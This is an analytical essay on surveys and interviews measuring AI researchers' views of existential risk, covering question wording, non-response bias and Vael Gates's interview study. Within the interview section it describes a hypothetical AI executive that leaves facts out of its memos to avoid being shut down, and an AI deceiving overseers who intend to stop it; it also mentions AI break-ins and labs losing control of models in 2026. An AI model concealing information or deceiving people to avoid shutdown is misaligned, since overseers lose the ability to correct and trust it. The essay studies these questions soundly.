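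The AI Impacts survey contains some evidence that many researchers think this way. In 2023, 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with incorrectly set goals came seventh. This is the same sample that gave the 5% median, and UCL's respondents ranked the two risks similarly the following year.

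This makes it hard to accept how the UCL team presented its result elsewhere. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". But the survey shows only that few researchers are *most* concerned about extinction, and the 3% excludes anyone for whom it was the second-greatest worry. The opposite mistake is to read the AI Impacts median as evidence that researchers worry intensely about extinction, which most of them probably don't.

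The AI Impacts question is more useful for deciding whether to act, because applying a threshold for action requires a probability. The UCL question is better for learning which concerns researchers would raise unprompted, and so which problems they might choose to work on. Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has a longstanding interest in existential risk and received funding for this survey from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on AI safety. The UCL team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A ranking of worries can't justify that recommendation without an argument about how likely and how large each harm is.

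### Asking people who already work on the risk

People who work on existential risk give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reported answers from 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25%, five times the usual AI Impacts figure, and their mean was 34%.

One reader complained in a comment that the result was an echo chamber. The reader said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central members, polled them, and then presented the answers as agreement among the field's leading thinkers. The reader guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. If this account of the invitations is right, the respondents' agreement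 is unsurprising, and the survey is weak evidence even of what AI safety specialists as a whole believe.

Still, people who join a field because they are worried may have good reasons to worry. Oncologists think about cancer more than other people do, and they are also the right people to ask about it. But oncologists can check their forecasts against what happens to their patients. The surveyed leaders have no such check, so the 25% could reflect greater knowledge, selection or both, and surveying more leaders chosen the same way would not show which.

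The leaders leaned slightly against putting additional resources into the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, which the survey report describes as perhaps the most surprising result for this audience. The commenter thought the question was confusing, so the result may mean little. But a high probability does not settle what to do. Someone could consistently think that the risk is 25% and that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, for example because nobody knows how to spend it well.

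Outside this circle, the answers also vary with the group and the question. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. These two results, like those of AI Impacts and UCL, are compatible. A person can be optimistic about where AI will end up and still find a catastrophe plausible. The phrase "AI experts believe" therefore means little unless the writer specifies which experts answered and what they were asked.

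### How old the answers are

Most of what people cite as AI researchers' current opinion is two or three years old. AI Impacts collected its latest answers between 5 and 24 October 2023. The UCL paper is dated March 2026, but its respondents answered in June and July 2024. Both groups answered before most of the advances of 2024 to 2026 and before the break-ins by AI models in July 2026.

Some of the forecasts in the AI Impacts survey have proved inaccurate. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI has since solved such problems. The same people might give different answers now, but being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of extinction. Newer answers wouldn't necessarily be more pessimistic, because between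 2022 and 2023 respondents moved their forecasts earlier without raising their estimates of the risk.

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% chose slower progress as the rate that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want a modest delay with people who want a complete halt, and a person may support a slowdown as a policy without giving that answer to a question about optimism. Unless the samples were similar, the results could also differ because of whom each team asked.

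The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* can't fill the gap either, because a petition collects only the names of people who agree and doesn't show what share of their colleagues do. Repeated expert panels, such as the one used for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are better for tracking changes of opinion.

### Uncertainty and support for safety research

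Many AI researchers are unsure how large the risk is, but most of them still want more done about it. In 2023, 70% said that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. If the argument from uncertainty were right, we would expect researchers who are unsure about the risk to see no need to act on it yet.

AI Impacts asked a random part of its sample about safety research, and 70% wanted more of it. Because this group was chosen at random, it is reasonable to assume that about 58% of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. On that assumption, at least 28% must have held both views, since 70% and 58% add up to 128%. Even if everyone in the 58% wanted more safety research, at least 12% of respondents must have wanted it while putting the risk below 5%, so they evidently did not see a low probability as a reason to do nothing.

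Support was much weaker for slowing AI development. The survey asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not hand the lead to a rival. 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. This is roughly what one would expect if respondents had an action threshold in mind, since research is cheap and hardly anyone loses by it, while a slowdown would also delay the benefits that most of them expected. They didn't explain their answers, though, so they may have had other reasons.

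The 70% figure does not necessarily reflect concern about extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI, and a researcher who cares only about unreliable medical software could support that. Other answers suggest less urgency. The survey summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system may carry out a request to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. A majority of 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. And 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though some of them must have meant other people's concerns and not their own.

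Surveys that don't mention extinction find a similar mix of views. In a study of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team cites, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. In another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly.

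A politician who says that the experts are too unsure to justify any action can't claim to be following the experts, since most of them would like at least one kind of action. This removes one source of support for the argument from uncertainty, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong, because most researchers could be mistaken about what their uncertainty implies.

Surveys could test the argument more directly by asking people for their action threshold as well as their probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey that did something like this with national security practitioners, who are not AI researchers but may have more say over policy. It asked them to compare the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. For 61% of them, the probability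 was at or above that threshold. Two people who gave very different probabilities could both be in the 61% if the one with the lower estimate was also less willing to take risks. The survey closed before the 2026 incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure they would have influenced the results.

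## How wording, answer format and non-response change survey results

Few people have ever worked out a probability of human extinction, so most survey respondents who are asked for one have to come up with a number on the spot. Their answers depend partly on how the researchers ask the question.

### Percentages and odds

The most extreme example comes from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. They were mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. A follow-up survey showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in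 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For extinction from any cause, the answers given as a percentage imply 400 million expected deaths, and those given as odds imply about 530. Many governments would ignore a risk of 530 expected deaths, though none could defend ignoring a risk of 400 million.

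The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The format alone may push answers up or down, because people are used to seeing percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, and long odds in lotteries. The examples may also affect answers. An answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds given for a newborn becoming president, so people may have looked for the rarest example on the list and rated extinction as slightly less likely. A better test would use four groups, pairing each format with either rare examples or common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. Until someone runs that test, there is no good reason to treat the answers in one format as what people really believe and those in the other as a mistake.

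Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, she argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would have typed 0 or 1. She adds that many respondents gave much higher figures, such as 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as "almost nothing". But the graduates' median was also 5% when they typed percentages, and it still fell sharply when the format changed, which may be because they had no settled guess.

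Grace's better evidence comes from comparing AI researchers by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. If 5% were a mistake that people correct when they think more, the first group should have given lower numbers, though worried people may also be the ones who think about the subject most. Grace knew of no other study in which answer format had so large an effect, and the study that found it did not involve AI researchers. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some degree. They tested four versions of the extinction question, but all four asked for a percentage, so the test can't rule this out.

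Medians can also jump when the wording stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Spencer Greenberg, each of more than 200 people recruited online, in which an identical question produced medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Even a small shift in opinion could explain this gap, because when answers fall into two distant groups, the median mostly depends on which group is larger. Suppose 51 people out of 100 say 1% and the other 49 say one in ten million, so the median is 1%. If two people switch from the higher answer to the lower one, the median becomes one in ten million, 100,000 times smaller, while the mean only falls from 0.51% to 0.49%.

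The answer options also affect the results. Six of Greenberg's eighteen options were below 1%. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could not give that answer.

Stated probabilities can still be informative. National surveys such as the US Health and Retirement Study ask people how likely various future events are, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that such answers have predictive validity despite known biases. But people can base those answers on what they know about their own health and finances, while nobody has experience of extinction to draw on.

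### All tasks and all occupations

AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, but they too give very different answers to nearly equivalent questions. Grace and colleagues asked one random part of their sample when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another part the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

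| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. A later date for occupations doesn't mean any individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each question. But both groups came from the same population, so a headline about "what AI researchers expect" could truthfully use either date.

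Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap between answers to the tasks question and the occupations question. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation harder to imagine. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

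A smaller change, to the answer format, also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half were given fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years away, and estimated the chance of reaching each milestone by then. The forecast date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The published date, 2047, gives the two methods equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

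Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the individual estimates, because if a question is biased in the same way each time, the bias largely cancels out. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the later of the two methods' estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from the round before. The researchers' timelines had clearly shortened, even though neither 2047 nor 2116 is very reliable as a date. By the same reasoning, the finding that their estimates of extinction risk did not rise that year is more reliable than the 5% figure itself.

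### The 23% chance that nobody had stated

Summarizing the answers can also introduce errors. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that answers repeated surveys about AI, and reported the first three in a white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The white paper and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, both presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

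In November 2025 critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might expect 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice her probability. Another panellist might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect everyone to agree afterwards about what happened. The share choosing "rapid" would then be either 100% or zero, so he could answer 40%, the average, or zero, the more likely result.

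The institute asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. It accepted the criticism, though, and by early December both texts said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't change the answers, and some panellists had probably misread the question too. At least one forecaster said he had. This was one question out of eighteen, so it doesn't discredit the panel, but it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole and therefore one of the most likely to make headlines.

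### Questions that assume advanced AI

Thomas Dietterich declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He objected in particular to the assumption in some questions that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

The assumption that such machines will exist doesn't explain the 5% median, because the three direct questions about extinction didn't include it and their medians were no lower. The assumption can still make a headline overstate the risk. If a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, her overall estimate of the risk from them is 2%, but a reporter who leaves out the condition will write 5%.

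Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. The criticism is fair, but more detail might not lower the answers. The one version of the question that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, had the highest median.

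Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer, and he wants funding for researchers who would. Grace largely agrees. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. They disagree about whether publishing the rough estimates in the meantime is useful. Grace thinks it is, because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which could have reassured the public if it had been true.

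### Who answers and who doesn't

When Dietterich refused to take part, the survey presumably lost an answer lower than most. If many sceptics refuse too, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. This is *non-response bias*, the error caused when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

Grace's team tried to limit non-response bias by paying each respondent $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". The invitation also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the team, so recipients could have found out more. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

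Grace also checked whether the result depended on respondents who were already worried about AI. Among those who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment was still 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion that safety activists skewed the survey by responding in large numbers, but weaker evidence against the possibility that people who find the subject silly didn't respond, since they may also have thought little about it and so be missing from this group.

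Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that junior people and people keen to be heard would be more likely to reply. She seems to have been right about junior people. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. The figure was 61% for people working in industry and 66% for women. These gaps don't all bias the results in the same direction. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so a sample that represented Asia better might have looked more worried. Comparing public records also can't detect differences of opinion about extinction between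 researchers with the same job and the same number of citations.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey finished it. To work out how much non-response could distort the results at worst, Grace supposes that the 5% who left were exactly the least concerned.

If 100 people start the survey and the five with the lowest estimates leave, 95 remain. The true median is around the 50th-lowest of the original 100 estimates, which is now the 45th of 95, or about the 47th percentile of the answers received. If the least concerned 5% of those who remain also skip the extinction question near the end, about 90 are left, and the true median is around the 40th of them, or roughly the 45th percentile. In the real data, the estimate at both percentiles is still 5%, because so many people gave exactly that number.

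On the question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the median was at least 5%. For the median to have been below 5% without dropout, more than 13% of those who started the survey would have had to leave, all of them with estimates below 5%.

The people who never started the survey are a much bigger problem. The team had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, so 15,681 people did not respond. The share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 9% if all of these people would have answered below 5%, and rise to about 94% if none of them would have. The responses alone are consistent with any share in between.

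Neither extreme is believable, but the median could fall below 5% without anything extreme. That would happen if just under 49% of the silent researchers would have given at least 5%, only about nine percentage points less than among those who answered. Another way to see this is to ask how much more willing the worried researchers (here, anyone who would say at least 5%) must have been to take part:

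| True share of researchers who would say at least 5% | How many times likelier they were to respond than the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.1 |
| 25% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 12.3 |

A ratio of 1.4 is plausible, given how much response rates varied with employer and seniority. A ratio of four is hard to believe because the invitation didn't mention risk, and a ratio of twelve would require something close to a boycott. The true median could well be 2% or 3%. For it to be close to zero, more than half of the researchers who didn't respond would have to put the risk close to zero, whereas at most 42% of those who did respond put it below 5%.

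The mean was 9% among researchers who answered the question about long-run effects. Even if everyone who did not answer would have said zero, the mean for all invited researchers would be about 1.4%. That would justify a precaution with an action threshold of 1%, but not one with a threshold of 4%.

### Why unstable answers don't point to zero

These calculations take each answer at face value, but the experiment with odds is a reason not to. AI researchers might also give far smaller numbers if asked for a "1-in-X" chance. This would be easy to test by giving a random half of the next sample that version of the question.

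Even a large drop in the estimates would not show that the risk is tiny. Someone who rejects the 5% estimate because it depends on the answer format has to reject the 1 in 15 million estimate for the same reason. That leaves a much wider range of possible probabilities, with no particular reason to favor the low end.

Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the probability of extinction by AI is 1 in 30 million, the graduates' answer in the odds format, and a 10% chance that it is 2%, their other answer. The weighted average is about 0.2%, nearly all of it from the answer this person thinks is probably wrong. On the estimates used so far, that is far too low to justify halting AI development, but it still means 16 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify many cheaper measures. To bring the average down to one in a million, the person would have to be more than 99.99% sure of the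 low answer. The experiment doesn't support that much confidence, because it shows that such answers change easily.

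## Interviews: how researchers answer the case for existential risk

Questionnaires rarely record why a researcher puts the risk at, say, 5%. An interviewer can ask for the reason, object to it and hear the reply. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this with 97 AI researchers in video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five by recommendation. The typical interviewee was about 30 years old, and PhD students were the largest group.

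### Four questions in order

Gates began by asking people what excited and worried them about AI and what the world might look like in 50 years. The core of the interview was four questions, most of which built on the ones before.

The first was whether AI would ever have the abilities needed to replace every human job, and if so, when. Gates loosely called this *AGI*, for artificial general intelligence, and used an AI chief executive as the example. Of the people who thought it would arrive, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.)

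The second question was about alignment. Gates asked people to imagine telling the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked whether the interviewees agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers meant, and that this was dangerous.

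In the third question, the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and must describe each one in a one-page memo. It notices that people shut it down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. This motive for avoiding shutdown is part of the basic case for existential risk, and Gates called it the problem of *instrumental incentives*.

| Claim | People who answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
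|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive | 96 | 73 | 30 |
| Advanced AI will miss its designers' intentions, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Advanced AI will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The columns overlap because people changed their answers as they talked. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the alignment argument at different points. The analysis counted anyone who ever accepted it as accepting it, which gives 58%. If it had counted only people who never rejected it, the share would have been at most 39%. Depending on the counting rule, the study could be reported as showing that most AI researchers accept the alignment argument or that most reject it. Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments.

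The labels are also rough. One person who knew what the study was about assigned most of them, and Gates corrected some but did not check them all.

The last question was whether the interviewee would work on alignment. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer, three already did and 13 were interested. Nearly all of the 13 first wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research problem or some incentive. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the earlier arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the true level of interest was probably lower than 13 in 55.

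### What the objections were about

If researchers dismissed the risk mainly because it is uncertain, we would expect them to raise uncertainty in their objections. The table lists their ten most prominent objections and compares them with the five meanings of "it's too uncertain" set out at the start.

| Objection | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Current progress gives no sign that AGI is coming | The probability is low |
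| Ordinary AI development will solve the alignment problem | The probability is low |
| Humans are badly aligned too, and the damage has limits | The probability is low |
| Designers won't give AI an objective that causes such trouble | The probability is low |
| Alignment doesn't have to be perfect | The probability is low |
| People, or other AI systems, will keep watch | The probability is low |
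| Tests will catch the problems before release | More evidence will come in time |
| Safety work has to wait until we know what kind of AGI it is for (7 people) | More evidence will come in time |
| Misuse of AI is a bigger problem (17 people) | Something else matters more |
| Other large-scale risks are more dangerous (11 people) | Something else matters more |

In six of the ten objections, researchers deny a premise of the case for risk. In two they put other problems first, and in two they rely on information that will arrive later. Only the objection that we don't know what kind of AGI to expect, which seven people raised, is based on uncertainty. This sorting involves some judgement. For instance, the label "ordinary development will solve it" covered very mixed answers, some of which may have been closer to "we'll see it coming".

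None of the ten includes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the probability cannot be known. Some interviewees were uncertain, most obviously those who couldn't say within a century or two when AGI might arrive, but few gave uncertainty as their reason for not worrying. Interviewees raised the fear that action may do harm mainly when discussing policy. Of the 28 with recorded views on policy, 11 thought policymakers didn't know enough, and five wanted regulation as long as it did not slow research.

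Replying that ignorance is no guarantee of safety would therefore not have answered most of these researchers. They had reasons for thinking things would be fine, so it is more useful to ask whether those reasons are good. Gates answered the objection about oversight by pointing out that an AI that reasons as well as a person may foresee that people intend to stop it, and could deceive them. Gates answered the comparison with badly aligned humans by saying that few people have as much power as such a system might, and that an AI could differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Both replies depend on AI becoming very capable, so they would not persuade someone who doubts that it will.

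Gates had more sympathy for waiting. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s could not have known about deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and would have struggled to do anything useful. The same may be true now if AGI is 300 years away. The argument is much weaker if AGI is 10 or 20 years away, so anyone who uses it needs a view on which is more likely.

### A neuroscientist who agreed and would not act

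Labels such as "accepted" leave out a lot of detail, as one of the published transcripts, *Interview with cvgig* (2022), shows. Asked when AGI would arrive, the interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, said that progress looked exponential, but so does the start of every curve that later flattens out. They thought AGI was at least 50 years away. When Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, they didn't know.

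Gates suggested that companies might get there by making existing systems larger, since DeepMind and OpenAI kept producing results that Gates had not expected. The neuroscientist called those results extremely impressive but stayed sceptical, because each advance takes so much work and any of the remaining steps could fail. They added that they did not want to do this kind of research, which might be biasing their answer.

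The neuroscientist "completely" agreed about alignment, but for their own reason. They doubted that a society, or even a company, could ever agree on what an AI should aim for. Gates pointed out that it might be hard to make an AI do what even one person wants. The neuroscientist agreed with that too, and said that a very long list of things could go wrong with a system nobody understands.

The neuroscientist's response to the memo story also came close to the argument without clearly addressing it. They found it ridiculous that anyone would tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit instead of happiness, and compared the danger to image-recognition systems, which can give absurd answers after tiny changes to a picture. Gates explained that the argument was instead about a system that plans well enough to work against the people who might switch it off. The neuroscientist replied that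 the pictures were only meant to show how easily things go wrong, and that a general AI would be much worse. It isn't clear from this whether they accepted the point about shutdown or a vaguer one about complex systems going wrong.

Gates then asked what would make them work on preventing long-term risks. They said it would take "huge evidence of the near advent" of such systems, or a sense that their own research was adding to the problem. They felt that people who understand the algorithms have some duty to confront these problems if they arise. For the moment they had other interests, and this was "something to get to eventually". When asked at the end, they didn't think they had changed their mind about anything.

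This comes close to the argument from uncertainty, since the neuroscientist accepts the danger, can't say when it will come and does nothing about it for now. But they were deciding about a career, and the threshold for giving up a field one enjoys is high, especially for someone whose skills may not fit the problem. Gates admitted to not doing technical safety work either. The same person could consistently want a government to fund that work. Their position also assumes that the evidence will arrive early enough for people to change fields and make progress, which the two didn't discuss.

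Interviewees can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. The neuroscientist was unusually frank about possible bias, but a researcher who would rather not think about the subject can easily produce a technical objection when a stranger asks for one.

### What remained after five months

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

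Those are high figures for a single conversation, but they don't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. Gates had no control group, such as researchers who spent the same hour discussing something else. Several striking AI results came out in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the email, and Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews. Someone whose views had shifted for either reason might have credited the conversation.

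The answers are also self-reported, and the interviewer asked the question. In the notes to an earlier release, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, independently of the strength of the arguments. Gates also thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, know the field and have some standing in it. But these qualities also make it harder for people to say that the conversation had no effect.

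A lasting effect also doesn't have to mean agreement. Of the 47 people in the follow-up who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. With so small a group, that difference could be due to chance, and for the shutdown argument, those who had accepted it were more likely to report a lasting effect. Still, at least some people who had rejected an argument reported one. They may have accepted the argument later, found it interesting, or become more sure it was wrong, but a yes-or-no question can't show which.

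The transcripts contain somewhat better evidence that researchers changed their views. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it would. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came after the denial. Readers can check this change in the transcripts, although a person who names a date after some friendly pressure may not hold that view for long.

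In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for signs that a researcher's interest would last. Neither a person's expectations about AGI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted a lasting effect or new action. The best predictor was whether the person said, at the end of the interview, that they had changed their mind about something. Its correlation with a later report of a lasting effect was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gates concludes that the question is worth asking in such conversations. It probably is, but the two questions are nearly the same, and anyone inclined to please the interviewer would say yes to both. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer about changing their mind, 24 said yes, and Gates had tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say so.

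Expressions of interest were a surprisingly poor guide to what people did. Of the 13 people who said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of them had taken new action. Twelve other people had, including a quarter of those who had said no to alignment work. If the true rate were a quarter in both groups, the chance of getting zero out of 11 would be only about 4%. But the analysts compared dozens of variables, so some results that unlikely will turn up by luck.

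Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities and to have more highly cited work. The same caution applies here, and Gates did not adjust for the number of correlations tested. If the finding holds up, it counts against the idea that only people on the fringe of the field take the risk seriously, but it would not show that the arguments are correct.

### Laboratories and universities

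Gates's interviewees were mostly not specialists in the subject, and they spoke before the release of ChatGPT. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people much closer to the subject for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about AI that can do AI research, and whether it could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last, until people are no longer needed. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics.

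Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, because Field and colleagues chose people who had worked on the subject, invited 182 and interviewed 25. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts made at a training programme for alignment researchers. The reasons people gave are more useful than the count. In 18 interviews, people said that automated research would make other dangers from AI worse because it speeds up everything. In 17, they feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

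The researchers disagreed mainly over whether there is a clear path from present systems to automated research. Those at the companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw a major obstacle. One PhD student argued that a language model could come up with easy ideas but not with one that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance. Not everyone fit this pattern. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher expected the change to be gradual, with no single day when somebody gets it working.

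Each side had an explanation for why the other was wrong. Company researchers said that academics can't discuss the subject without risking their funding, and one participant described being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have strong reasons to exaggerate. Some company researchers also acknowledged that people who believe in the risk tend to leave universities for the companies, which would divide opinion between the two even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

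These points may all be true, but they don't bear on whether AI can automate research. The better arguments were about track records. One former company researcher recalled that people inside the labs had heard confident predictions of obstacles every two years and had seen those predictions fail. Academics could point to decades of broken promises about AI. The record of predicted obstacles is more recent and concerns the systems in question, so it probably deserves more weight, but we can't conclude from it that AI will overcome the next obstacle too.

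People who took the risk seriously disagreed about remedies. Field and colleagues found participants split on *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments if an AI system crosses them. One forecaster thought that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. Another participant said that a limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, because they were unsure how AI would develop. Casper and colleagues defend much the same preference for process rules.

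Transparency may also affect whether a warning comes in time. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them private, outsiders who are waiting to see the danger for themselves may be looking at older models.

### Optimists who had thought about it

The case for optimism can be stronger than the quick objections in Gates's interviews. In 2019 AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys, held long conversations with four researchers who expected AI safety to work out more or less by default. Rohin Shah, one of the four, later summarised the conversations. All four knew the arguments for risk well and found the traditional versions unconvincing. They also thought the problem would be easier to solve later, with more powerful systems to study.

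Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who would warn in 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, was one of the optimists. He thought the argument for catastrophe could fail at any of several points. There might be no real problem, a modest effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He estimated that AI risk lowered the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve this. In terms of the action threshold, that effort could save 5% of everything at stake, which would justify a great deal of spending. His later warning does not necessarily mean that he has become more pessimistic about the outcome, since 10% is already a meaningful risk, but it is notable for how soon he now thinks the danger could come.

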